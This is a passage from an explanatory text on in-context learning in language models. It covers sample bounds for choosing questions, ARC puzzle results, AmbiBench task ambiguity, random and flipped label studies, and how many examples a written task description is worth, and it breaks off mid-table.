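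For the names column, the method would ask about George Ciprian Necula rather than Paul Okafor. Gulwani's highlighted cells serve much the same purpose, but Chan and Cotterell can say how many questions the method needs. Let p be the share of the initial weight on programs that behave correctly on the set of possible inputs. Suppose each answer carries at least γ bits of information, which for one bit means that no answer had a probability above one half. If p is at most one half, the number of questions is at most

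⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the correct behaviour starts with a weight of 1 in 1,024 and every answer carries one bit, ten questions are enough. Unlike the bound for random examples, this formula doesn't contain the permitted error. A stricter standard does require a larger set of possible inputs, but the user only has to answer for the ones the method asks about. Indirectly, a larger set can still raise the number of questions, since fewer programs behave correctly on all of it.

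The guarantee depends on the prior. The method can stop at a wrong program if the program fits every answer given and the prior gave its behaviour more weight than the correct behaviour. On CodeARC, choosing inputs this way raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model alone, and used up to 10.5 fewer examples. The improvement held for most of the models tested, but not all. Chan and Cotterell found that the main limit was the language model's poor estimates of which programs were plausible.

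### Puzzles made of coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their output grids, then a new input for which the solver has to produce the output. The format resembles the before-and-after pairs that specify photo edits, but a program can check every cell of an ARC answer.

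*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Each input has two panels side by side with a grey column between them. The output is a single panel that marks the cells filled in both input panels. The solver isn't told about the overlap or the colour of the marks and has to work out both from three examples.

As in the number game, many rules fit the examples. People solve the puzzle because they see two panels rather than a table of colours, so "filled in both" is one of the first rules they would try.

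ARC relies on this kind of knowledge throughout. Its puzzles require hardly any facts or language, but the solver must treat a patch of coloured cells as an object, count, and recognise symmetry or one shape inside another. FlashFill's designer wrote the equivalent knowledge into its language and ranking, whereas an ARC solver has to bring its own. The examples pick out the intended rule only if the solver finds the same rules natural as the puzzle's author did.

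Language models at first did very badly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC from 2025 on which people averaged 60% at launch. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%, a score verified by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. OpenAI reports 95.0% for its later GPT-6 Astra. The puzzles had no more examples in 2026 than in 2025, so the improvement came from the models and how they were run. Some of it may have come from developers training their models on many similar puzzles, which can give the models expectations that suit ARC in particular.

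### Examples that cover the length and depth tested

Engdahl and colleagues built BDH-CQ, a very small model (150 million parameters) trained on ARC-like puzzles. It solves new puzzles by in-context learning and writes the output grids directly, without ever stating a rule. Given two attempts per puzzle, it solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles of the first ARC, at a computed cost of less than a tenth of a cent per puzzle.

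On a related set of puzzles with three test inputs each, the model got 78% of the outputs right but solved all three for only 59% of the puzzles. The gap was widest for puzzles about copying shapes, where it got 19 of 30 outputs right and completed 2 of 10 puzzles. If each output had an independent 19-in-30 chance of being right, it would complete two or three. So the model doesn't seem to have applied one rule consistently on these puzzles, much like the network that wrote spreadsheet answers without a program.

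Engdahl and colleagues then generated new puzzles to find out how far the model could carry a rule beyond its examples. Each puzzle had three examples, and the test inputs could be longer or more complicated than any of them. Two kinds of rule carried over perfectly:

- Extending a line to the edge of the grid worked for distances of up to 8, after examples with distances of 1 to 3. The model got all 48 outputs right.
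- Copying a shape to several marked places worked for up to four places, after examples with one or two. Again, all 48 outputs were right.

When the task was to sort bars by height, the examples had two to four bars. The model was almost always right with up to five, but its accuracy fell with more. It got 29 of 36 outputs right with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven, and 1 of 24 with eight. In puzzles about nested frames, the examples were up to three frames deep. The model did well at a depth of four and got 29 of 36 outputs right at a depth of five.

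A person who understood the rule from four bars could easily apply it to eight. The model might have failed because it hadn't inferred that the rule extends to eight bars, or because it couldn't sort eight bars even with the right rule. To separate these explanations, Engdahl and colleagues gave it the same test inputs after two sets of examples. One set stopped at a length or depth of three to four. The other included one example at the length or depth of the test.

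| Test | Examples in the prompt | Right at the first attempt, of 24 | Right in either of two attempts, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bars to sort | Shorter than the test | 0 | 0 |
| Eight bars to sort | One as long as the test | 12 | 13 |
| Frames five deep | Shallower than the test | 15 | 19 |
| Frames five deep | One as deep as the test | 16 | 24 |

A single example with eight bars raised the sorting score from zero to about half. Lack of coverage was therefore a large part of the problem, but the model still failed on almost half the inputs after seeing an example of the right length.

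For the frames, Engdahl and colleagues conclude that the model failed mostly because it did not extend the rule to greater depth, but the evidence is weaker than the perfect score suggests. The deeper example produced only one more correct answer at the first attempt, and the rest of the gain came from the second. The model was also close before it was given that example. In the earlier test at a depth of five, its best attempts had more than 99.9% of cells right on average, and the errors usually came from misclassifying one region as inside or outside a frame. With eight bars, by contrast, only 3 of 24 outputs even had the right dimensions.

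Examples can also fail to cover a combination of steps. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested open language models on two-step tasks, such as replacing two words with their opposites and then swapping them. Symbols next to the words indicated which steps to perform. More examples of the complete task improved accuracy, but more examples of the separate steps usually reduced it, even though they showed how to do each part. For Llama-13B, a model from 2023, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per step rose from 2 to 30. The models often matched the new input to examples of one step and carried out only that step.

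## The AmbiBench test: examples that fit more than one task

When a model fails a grid puzzle, it is often unclear whether it inferred the wrong rule or couldn't apply the right one. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a test in which every rule is easy to apply, so most of the difficulty is in choosing between rules. The learner labels short sentences X or Y, and every sentence has two features that could explain its label.

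| Example sentence | One possible task | The other possible task |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher is in the museum. | Person or animal? | Indoors or outdoors? |
| He is in the museum with the rabbi. | Religious or secular leader? | "He" or "she"? |
| Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. | Proper name or not? | Negated or not? |

These three pairs make six tasks. Suppose "The hawk is in the canyon" is labeled X and "The director is in the museum" is labeled Y. X could mean either an animal or an outdoor place. A label for "The hiker is in the meadow" would show which, because it would be Y if the label depends on the subject and X if it depends on the place.

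### With and without a clear instruction

In one experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences that fitted two possible tasks, followed by a new sentence for which the tasks gave different answers. Some prompts began with a clear instruction, such as to answer X if the sentence contains an animal and Y otherwise. In the others, the words "category withheld" replaced the mention of an animal. Each model received 720 prompts of each kind.

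With the category withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, since nothing in the prompt determined the answer. The exception was negation, where people got every sentence right. They apparently assumed that the task was about the word "not", while the models showed no such prior. But probably fewer than ten people saw the negation task with the category withheld, since only 84 took part in this experiment and each saw one prompt.

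With the clear instruction, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did almost as well. OpenAI had trained both using human feedback. The other models did much worse, including equally large ones without this training and smaller ones with it.

### Twenty examples and no clear instruction

In another experiment, the instruction never named the category. The learner labelled twenty sentences and saw the correct answer after each. Ninety-six people took part, and each model again received 720 prompts.

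This time text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the people, who did about as well as two models trained without human feedback. One of those two was curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, which reliably beat the 175-billion-parameter davinci. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best result superhuman, because the participants were a single sample of online workers who may have become tired or distracted.

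Every model did considerably worse than an ideal learner that knows the two possible tasks. This learner guesses while both tasks fit the examples and makes no mistakes once only one does.

### How long both tasks keep fitting

Let r be the share of inputs in which the two features agree. For the sentences about places, they agree when an animal is outdoors or a person is indoors. Suppose the place determines the label. The subject explains the labels equally well if the features agreed in all n examples, which has probability r^n. It also explains them if the features disagreed in all n, because the learner doesn't know in advance which letter goes with which value. So both tasks still fit after n examples with probability

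r^n + (1 − r)^n

AmbiBench chooses each feature at random with equal odds, so r is 0.5. Both tasks still fit half the time after two examples, one time in 16 after five, and about one time in 524,000 after twenty. The ideal learner is therefore right about 97% of the time after five examples.

A learner could do slightly better than that. When both tasks still fit the examples, they give the same answer for half of all new sentences, so the learner only has to guess on the other half. This would raise accuracy after five examples to about 98%. The models fell short of even the lower standard.

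| Share of inputs in which the features agree (r) | Both tasks fit after 5 examples | Examples needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 | 100% | no number is enough |

Extra candidate features add little to the number of examples needed, as long as they vary independently of the right one. With 1,000 irrelevant features, each at r = 0.5, the chance that any of them still fits after sixteen examples is below 5%. A single feature that almost always agrees with the right one is a much bigger problem. Someone who knows about that feature can rule it out with two chosen examples, such as a hawk in a canyon and a hawk in a museum. If these get different labels, the label can't depend on the subject.

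People who don't know about a feature may choose examples in which it never varies. Tamkin and colleagues describe an employee who gives text-davinci-002 two examples of commands that create online storage for a named person. By chance, both names are Japanese and both commands put the storage in Japan. For a new person, Margaret Richards, the model could use Japan again or pick a region that suits the name.

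The model changed the region only some of the time, and far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more example with a name of the same origin, it handled other names of that origin almost perfectly. In a long command with many settings, the employee might not have noticed the ambiguity.

### Practice on ambiguous prompts

Tamkin and colleagues were surprised that human-feedback training helped models so much in using examples, since OpenAI had described it as training to follow instructions. They suspected that some of the training prompts combined a vague instruction with examples, so the model had to work out the instruction's meaning from the examples. OpenAI had not released the data, so Tamkin and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning davinci, which had not been trained on human feedback.

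The fine-tuning data for davinci consisted of 272 prompts from four of the six tasks. Each prompt contained between 4 and 20 labelled sentences, for a total of roughly 3,300. On the other two tasks, whose features had not appeared in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned davinci caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples.

A control version used the same kinds of sentences but varied only one feature within each prompt. If the place varied, for instance, all the subjects might be animals. Fine-tuning on these control prompts brought no improvement. The feature that changed between sentences determined the label, so a model could succeed without comparing two explanations. In the ambiguous prompts both features changed, and the model could predict later labels only by tracking which feature had matched the earlier ones. It probably learned to do this,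 which would explain why the skill carried over to unfamiliar features. OpenAI's data may have worked the same way, but that is a guess.

### Choosing among tasks the model already knows

The ideal learner for AmbiBench already knows both tasks and only has to choose between them. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that in-context learning in general works this way. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, and GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Biographies in its training text typically give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from, and it can use the same ability to infer what a list of examples has in common.

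In this account, the model's prediction is an average over tasks:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The weight of each task, P(task | prompt), is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the examples under that task. Suppose an unusual task starts with a thousandth of the weight of a common one, but makes each example ten times as probable. The two tasks have equal weight after three examples, and after four the unusual task has ten times the weight of the common one.

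Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows, if the right task is among those behind the training text and is distinct enough from every other task to outweigh the oddness of the prompt. The prompt is odd because ordinary text, such as a biography of Einstein, would rarely move straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof assumes that the text comes from a simplified mathematical process and that the model has learned its training text perfectly. The theory doesn't explain why, in experiments on small artificial datasets, larger models learned better from examples even when they predicted the training text only as well as smaller ones.

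### Random labels in the prompt

Replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones only slightly lowered language models' performance in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), although wrong labels should mislead a model that infers the task from examples. The study tested six models, with two ways of getting an answer from each, on 26 datasets, including sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions. With 16 examples per prompt, performance usually fell by no more than 5 points, and on average by 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

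Other changes to the examples mattered more:

- Sentences from an unrelated source, in place of typical inputs, cost 3–16 points in most of the set-ups tested.
- Random English words as labels cost 5–16 points when the model predicted the label directly.
- Leaving out either the inputs or the labels made the examples about as useful as none, or worse.

The examples therefore showed what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to format them. The models could already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

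Xie and colleagues' account can largely accommodate this. With two labels, about half of the random ones fit ordinary sentiment analysis and half fit the reverse, so they roughly cancel out, much as random label noise does in training. The prior then favours the ordinary task. Consistently wrong labels are harder to explain, because they all support the reversed task. Yet in three of the four settings in which Min and colleagues tried them, models kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10%. The account can accommodate these results only if the prior gives the reversed task very little weight.

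Min and colleagues also found exceptions, including one model whose performance on a set of financial news sentences fell by nearly 14 points with random labels. AmbiBench is another reason not to conclude that models ignore the labels. Both tasks in a pair use the same sentences, layout and two letters as labels, so a model can tell which task is intended only from how the sentences are labelled.

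### Flipped labels and the size of the model

A stricter test flips every label, so that positive reviews are marked "negative" and negative ones "positive". Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, did this with 16 examples per label and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score well below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer 77.5% of the time.

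Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning. Large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a lot, so the small models had been relying on the labels' meanings.

Training models to follow instructions made them better at learning such arbitrary labels but less likely to follow flipped ones. When the examples had flipped labels, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% against the correct labels, while the instruction-trained versions never fell below chance. But text-davinci-002 did follow flipped labels, even though it had also been trained to follow instructions.

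Results from 2025 are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B followed the flipped labels on about 52% of movie reviews, so it did not consistently use either the usual meaning of the labels or the new one. The paper's main claim is that models override the usual meaning exactly 0% of the time, but this follows from its definition of an override, which requires an answer to match both the true label and the flipped one. That is impossible. The prompts also included a written instruction to give the sentiment of each review, which contradicted the examples.

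*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested could learn flipped labels from the prompt, including some with little more than a billion parameters. Part of the disagreement with Jerry Wei and colleagues may come from scoring, because the paper counts any gain over no examples as learning, whereas they looked for accuracy well below chance. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a language model needed substantially more examples to follow flipped labels than to adopt a persona, as Xie and colleagues' account predicts for a task with a low prior weight.

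Fine-tuning can work better than examples in the prompt when the labels contradict their usual meaning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model decides whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Examples in the prompt worked very badly on their own, while fine-tuning did much better, especially when combined with them.

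### When every example has the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, confirmed that random labels do little harm, then gave six small models eight examples that all had the same label. The models had to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When every example was labelled "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, had an accuracy of 42% with seven "cat" labels and zero with eight.

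"Always answer cat" fits eight such examples perfectly, so an ideal learner might choose it too. Liu's argument against Xie and colleagues relies on another condition, in which the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words. The models gave those five words 42–67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu thinks a learner that infers tasks should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. But such labels are good evidence that the next answer will also be a nonsense word, even if they don't show which one, so this result doesn't clearly rule out that the models were inferring a task.

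Readings from Llama-3.2-1B's internal layers suggest that it did recognise the animal. Its middle layers favoured the correct answer almost every time, even when all the labels were the same, and later layers replaced it with the label from the prompt. A model can therefore recognise the input correctly and still answer wrongly because of its guess about which answers are allowed.

Liu's largest model had 8 billion parameters and Krishna Kumar's had 12 billion. Given how much size mattered in 2023, neither study is a good guide to the leading models of 2026.

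### A preference for the simpler rule

When two rules fit every example, a learner can still use the simpler one. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on random sequences of symbols. In some sequences, the next symbol depended only on the last one, and in others it depended on the last three. A three-symbol rule can ignore two of the symbols, so rules of that kind could fit all the sequences. But when a new sequence depended only on the last symbol, the network predicted from that symbol alone.

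Deora and colleagues explain this with the same kind of inference. A more flexible kind of rule spreads its probability over more possible sequences and so gives less to each one. For V symbols, a sequence of length T and a rule that looks back s steps, the logarithm of the sequence's probability is approximately

fit − ½ V^s (V − 1) ln T

With three symbols and a sequence of 300, the penalty is about 17 for rules that look back one step and 154 for rules that look back three. If both fit equally well, the one-step rules score much better. If each symbol depends on the previous three, the three-step rules' advantage in fit grows in proportion to the sequence length T, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of T, so the three-step rules score better once the sequence is long enough.

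The preference depended on the training. Networks trained only on the complex kind of sequence kept using three symbols even when one was enough.

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven binary digits. The label was either a copy of the first digit (the simple rule) or the majority value of three digits. When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4's answers mostly matched the simple rule on new strings where the two rules gave different labels. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with the majority rule. However, the simple rule always used the first digit, so GPT-4 may partly have been favouring that position.

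A preference for simplicity gives no help with most of AmbiBench, where "contains an animal" and "is set outdoors" are about equally simple.

### Asking the model to state the task

Users can check for a misunderstanding by asking the model which task it inferred. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) gave models five examples of a task and asked for the instruction behind them. The 24 tasks included forming plurals, finding opposites and making sentences more formal. They scored each instruction by giving it to a model without the examples and measuring how well the model did the task.

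Instructions written by people scored 66.4 on average. Those from InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6, and those from the original GPT-3 scored 6.5. Some of InstructGPT's instructions showed what had gone wrong. For plurals, its instruction was to add "s" to the end of each word, which works for "cat" but not for "child". For opposites, it was "Reverse the input."

A stated rule can also show a user that the examples are ambiguous. In an example from Honovich and colleagues, the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words containing a "t" or the words with three letters. A user who wanted three-letter words would notice the mistake at once if the model described the other task. Five examples were usually enough to avoid this confusion in the tasks they studied, but the researchers expected more complex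 instructions to need more.

A model's description of its task may not match the rule it uses. After twenty AmbiBench examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models to name the withheld category. The models sometimes succeeded, mainly for religious leaders and proper names, but struggled with the other four tasks even though they labelled the sentences well. A wrong description is therefore weak evidence that the model will label new inputs wrongly. To find out which task the model has inferred, a user can give it an input for which the possible tasks require different answers.

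## How many examples a written description is worth

Someone who can describe a task in words can often collect examples of it too, and may want to know which is the better use of their time. One way to compare the two is to measure how many more examples a learner would need to do equally well without the description. If it would need 50 more, the description is worth 50 examples.

### An early count

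Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, counted how many training examples a prompt was worth for RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter language model trained to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned it on eight tasks in two ways. One version had a generic output layer with a numbered output for each class, and it had to learn what each number meant during fine-tuning. The other version used a prompt that turned each input into a text with a blank, which the model filled with a word such as "yes" or "no". For questions about a passage, the prompt put "Based on the previous passage" before the question and a blank after it.

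They trained both versions on anywhere from 10 examples to the full dataset, in 1,892 runs, and plotted accuracy against the number of examples. They measured the prompt's value as the average horizontal distance between the two curves.

To find out where the gain came from, they also replaced the answer words with random first names, so the model might have to write "Mary" for "yes". The table shows the results for five tasks.

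| Task | Value of the whole prompt, in examples | Value with first names as answers | Added by meaningful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 | 3,355 | 150 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 | 299 |
| RTE (a smaller set like MNLI) | 282 | −122 | 404 |
| CB (a very small set like MNLI) | 90 | 12 | 78 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | −424 | −70 | −354 |

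The largest value, for MNLI, is less than 1% of the dataset's 392,702 examples. Almost all of the gain remained when the answers were first names, so most of it can't have come from telling the model what the answers meant. The wording of the prompt rarely mattered either, since results usually varied less between prompts for the same task than between repeated runs with one prompt. If the prompts had worked mainly as descriptions, better descriptions should have helped more. Part of the gain Le Scao and Rush measured probably came from presenting the task as a blank to fill in, which is what the model was trained to do.

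The counts also don't explain why a description is worth thousands of examples for one task and less than nothing for another.

### Specificity and reliability

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculate what a description should be worth to an ideal learner. They treat a description as a prior. Two properties determine how useful this prior is:

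- *Specificity* is how little the description leaves open, assuming it is about the right task. "Write this report as an accountant" leaves most of the task open, and a step-by-step procedure leaves little.
- *Reliability* is the probability, p, that the description is about the right task. An instruction may be out of date, for example, or meant for something else.

If a learner with the description and n examples has the same error as a learner with n* examples and no description, the description is worth n* − n examples. Nguyen and colleagues call this the effective sample size, a term from statistics. Unlike Le Scao and Rush's average, it can change as the learner sees more examples.

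The number of examples a written description is worth can be calculated for tasks in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a removal firm prices each job from five measurements, such as the distance and the volume of furniture, by multiplying each one by a fixed rate and adding the results. The price also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner has to find the five rates. The measurements are independent and scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. Before the learner knows anything about the firm, its uncertainty about each rate has a variance of 10, so being wrong by 3 would be normal.

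The description is a note that lists the rates. If each rate in the note is typically off by τ, the note's specificity is its precision, c = 1/τ². For example, if τ is 0.1, the precision is 100.

### A note that is certainly right

The value of a reliable note comes from comparing two errors, both measured as the average squared error in the predicted price, leaving out the random variation. With d rates to find:

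1. With the note and no examples, the uncertainty about each rate has a variance of 1/c. The errors from the d rates add up to d/c, which is 5/100 = 0.05 for this note.
2. With t examples and no note, the error would be d/t if the examples gave equally good information about every rate and every combination of rates. Randomly chosen jobs don't do this, and the unevenness raises the error to d/(t − d − 1), provided t is larger than d + 1 and the learner knew very little to begin with.
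3. The two errors are equal when t − d − 1 = c, so the note is worth

c + d + 1 examples.

With five rates and a precision of 100, the formula gives 106 examples. It is less accurate for vague notes. At a precision of 1 it gives 7, but the actual value is 5.9.

The note's value falls slightly once the learner has examples. After 100 examples, it is worth 103. After many more, the unevenness hardly matters, and each new example adds about one unit of precision to every rate. The note adds 99.9 units to the learner's initial 0.1, so its value approaches 99.9 examples.

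Leaving something out of the note reduces its value much more. If the note gives only three of the five rates, just as precisely, it is worth 3.2 examples on its own, because the two missing rates account for nearly all the remaining error. This may partly explain why grammar explanations that leave out most of the vocabulary help so little with translation. After 100 examples, the learner knows the two missing rates fairly well, so the precision of the other three matters more, and the partial note is worth 44 examples.

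### A note that may be wrong

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the note belongs to another firm and so contains no information about this one. Without examples, the learner can't tell whether the note is right, so its best guess for each rate is the listed rate multiplied by p = 0.9, a compromise between the listed rate and the average rate of zero.

If the note is right and very precise, this guess is too small by a tenth of the rate. The squared error for each rate is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 on average, which makes 0.5 for all five. If the note is wrong, the learner has both the original uncertainty about the rate and the error from following an unrelated number. That comes to 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 18.1 for each rate, or 90.5 for all five. The average over both cases is

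0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 90.5 = 9.5.

Nearly all of this error comes from the one note in ten that is wrong, and making the note more precise doesn't reduce it. In general, the error can't go below (1 − p²) times the error of a learner with neither a note nor examples, which is 50 here.

A learner without the note can get to the same level with very few examples. Each of the first few examples settles one combination of rates, so t examples leave about d − t of them as uncertain as before, and the error is about (d − t)/d of what it was at the start. This equals 1 − p² when t = p²d. However specific the note is, it is therefore worth about

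p²d examples

before the learner has seen any. With p = 0.9 and five rates, this is 4.05. The formula assumes that the learner starts with almost no knowledge of the rates. With the variance of 10 used here, the limit is about 4.7. Raising the precision from 1 to 100 increases the value of a reliable note from 5.9 to 106, but it increases the value of this unreliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7.

Nguyen and colleagues show that some limit always exists when the learner is judged by squared error, though the exact limit depends on the set-up. If a description is wrong with probability 1 − p, at least a fraction 1 − p of the original error remains, whatever the task.

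### How examples rescue a doubtful note

The limit applies only while the learner cannot check the note. The table shows how the value of each note changes after 100 examples.

| Note | Value before any examples | Value after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| All five rates, precise, certainly right | 106 | 103 |
| All five rates, precise, 90% likely to be right | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Three of the five rates, precise, certainly right | 3.2 | 44.0 |
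| All five rates, very rough, certainly right | 4.7 | 0.45 |

The precise but doubtful note and the very rough note are equally useful at first. After 100 examples, the doubtful note is worth 83.5 examples, while the rough one is worth less than half an example because the learner's own estimates are already better.

A few dozen examples give the learner a fair estimate of all five rates. If the note is right, its rates will be close to these estimates. A note from another firm would typically be off by about 4.5 on each rate, so it is very unlikely to match all five by accident. The learner can therefore use the note at full precision when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. After many examples, the note's value approaches 0.9 × 99.9, or about 90 examples. A 10% chance that the note is wrong removes almost all of its value to a learner without examples, but only about a tenth to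 a learner with many.

The note's value is still 4.6 after three examples, then rises to 6.7 after five and 18.5 after eight. When there are fewer examples than rates, some combinations of rates are still unknown, and most of the error comes from the cases where the note is wrong.

### Learning how far to trust descriptions

Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on tasks of this kind. The networks received the rates in the note but weren't told how precise or reliable the notes were, so they had to learn this from the training tasks. When test notes were as reliable as training notes, most of the networks came close to the ideal learner. The biggest shortfall was for reliable notes with a precision of 10, which were worth 14.3 examples to the networks and 16.1 to the ideal learner.

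When the notes' reliability changed, the networks gave them the same weight as in training. Networks trained on notes that were right 90% of the time still gave them less than full weight when every note in the test was right, and got only 60% of the possible value.

The opposite change, from only correct notes in training to one wrong note in ten at test, did little harm until the networks also had examples. After six or more examples, these networks did worse with a note than without one. They kept following the note even when the examples contradicted it. Networks trained on notes that were wrong just 1% of the time didn't have this problem, apparently because they had learned to check the note against the examples.

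### Six language models and a hidden average

Language models haven't been trained on these tasks, so Nguyen and colleagues gave them simpler ones and stated the precision in the prompt. Each task has a hidden average. The model is given a few numbers scattered around it with a standard deviation of 60, and has to predict the next one. The description is an extra sentence about where the average came from, such as a normal distribution centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 30.

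If the standard deviation in the description is 10, the description is as precise as 36 numbers, because (60/10)² = 36. The d + 1 from the earlier formula doesn't apply, since there are no random inputs. The ideal predictor gives the description a weight of 36 and each number a weight of 1, so after four numbers the description gets 90% of the weight.

They tested each model on 200 tasks, with one, two and four numbers in the prompt, and took the median of the description's three values. By this method, the most precise description was worth 34.6 examples to the ideal predictor. They ran five of the models with and without reasoning, which is text that the model writes to work out its answer. They couldn't turn reasoning off for the sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square distance from the hidden average, with four numbers in the prompt.

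| Model | Value without reasoning | Value with reasoning | Typical error without reasoning | Typical error with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 18.1 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | over 60 | 26.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | over 60 | 23.7 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 10.1 |
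| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the description's value. A program that ignored the numbers and always answered with the average given in the description would have had a typical error of about 10, lower than that of any of the five models. The models made their predictions worse by giving too much weight to a few scattered numbers, even though they had a precise description.

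With reasoning, the first four models in the table came within 0.3 of the ideal predictor's typical error, however many numbers they were given. Haiku 5.5 did badly when it was given only one number, and gpt-oss-20b made mistakes in arithmetic.

The measure can overstate a description's value when a learner makes poor use of examples, as the two values "over 60" show. Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b stopped improving after about 32 numbers, so in the tests their error with examples never got as low as their error with the description.

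A model could also do well on this test by trusting every description, since the more precise ones were more accurate. To check, Nguyen and colleagues gave the models the same accurate descriptions but stated a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. The descriptions' value to the ideal predictor fell to 13.7. Their value to GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning fell to between 11 and 14, so these models were using the stated precision.

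### When the prompt admits that the description may be wrong

In another test, the prompt added that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the average was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. One description in ten was in fact wrong.

Suppose the description puts the average at 510, give or take 10, and the first number is 700. With a standard deviation of 60, 700 would be unusual if the description is right, but ordinary if the average could be anywhere between 100 and 999. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the description is right falls from 90% to about 29%. If the second number is also 700, it falls below 1%. If the first number had been 548 instead, the probability would have risen to about 98%.

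The description was worth 5.0 examples to a predictor that updated the probability this way, and 0.3 to one that kept it at 90%. With reasoning, it was worth 5.0 examples to Opus 4.6, 4.8 to GPT-6 Sol and 3.2 to Haiku 5.5, so these models were checking the description against the numbers. Without reasoning, it was worth about 1 example to both Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol.

The models needed to be told what would be true if the description was wrong. In one variant, the prompt gave the description a 50% chance of being wrong and described the average only as "unknown" otherwise. On tasks where updating that probability clearly changed the prediction, Nguyen and colleagues found that at most 5% of GPT-6 Sol's answers were closer to the updated prediction than to one that kept the probability at 50%. The share was 92–97% when the prompt gave the range from 100 to 999 as the alternative. For Opus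 4.6, the share was 4–32% with "unknown" and 100% with the range.

To tell whether a number counts against the description, a learner needs some idea of what numbers to expect if the description is wrong. The ideal predictor also had to assume a range, so the models weren't necessarily making a mistake. But in ordinary use, people almost never say what would be true if their instructions were wrong.

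### A filing rule in ordinary words

Few descriptions include a standard deviation, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested notes in plain language. In their task, a company files each message in folder A or folder B. Each message has six yes/no properties, such as whether it requests a payment or concerns travel. A message goes into folder A if two particular properties have the required values, and into folder B otherwise. There are 60 possible rules.

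A broad note says only that travel is one of the two properties, which leaves 20 of the 60 rules. Before the ideal learner has seen any sorted messages, this note is worth nothing because it doesn't change any predictions. Any given message has a one-in-four chance of going into folder A under the 20 remaining rules, as it does under all 60. After the learner has seen two sorted messages, the note is worth 1.4 more sorted messages. A description that is useless on its own can therefore help a learner interpret examples.

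A specific note tells the learner that a message must request a payment to go into folder A, and that the other property in the rule is travel. That leaves two possible rules, which disagree about every message that requests a payment. Half of all messages do, so two sorted messages identify the rule three times out of four. After those two messages, the note is worth 11.4 further messages to the ideal learner. With reasoning, it is worth 9.9 to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol.

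| Note | Value with no sorted messages | With two | With four |
|---|---|---|---|
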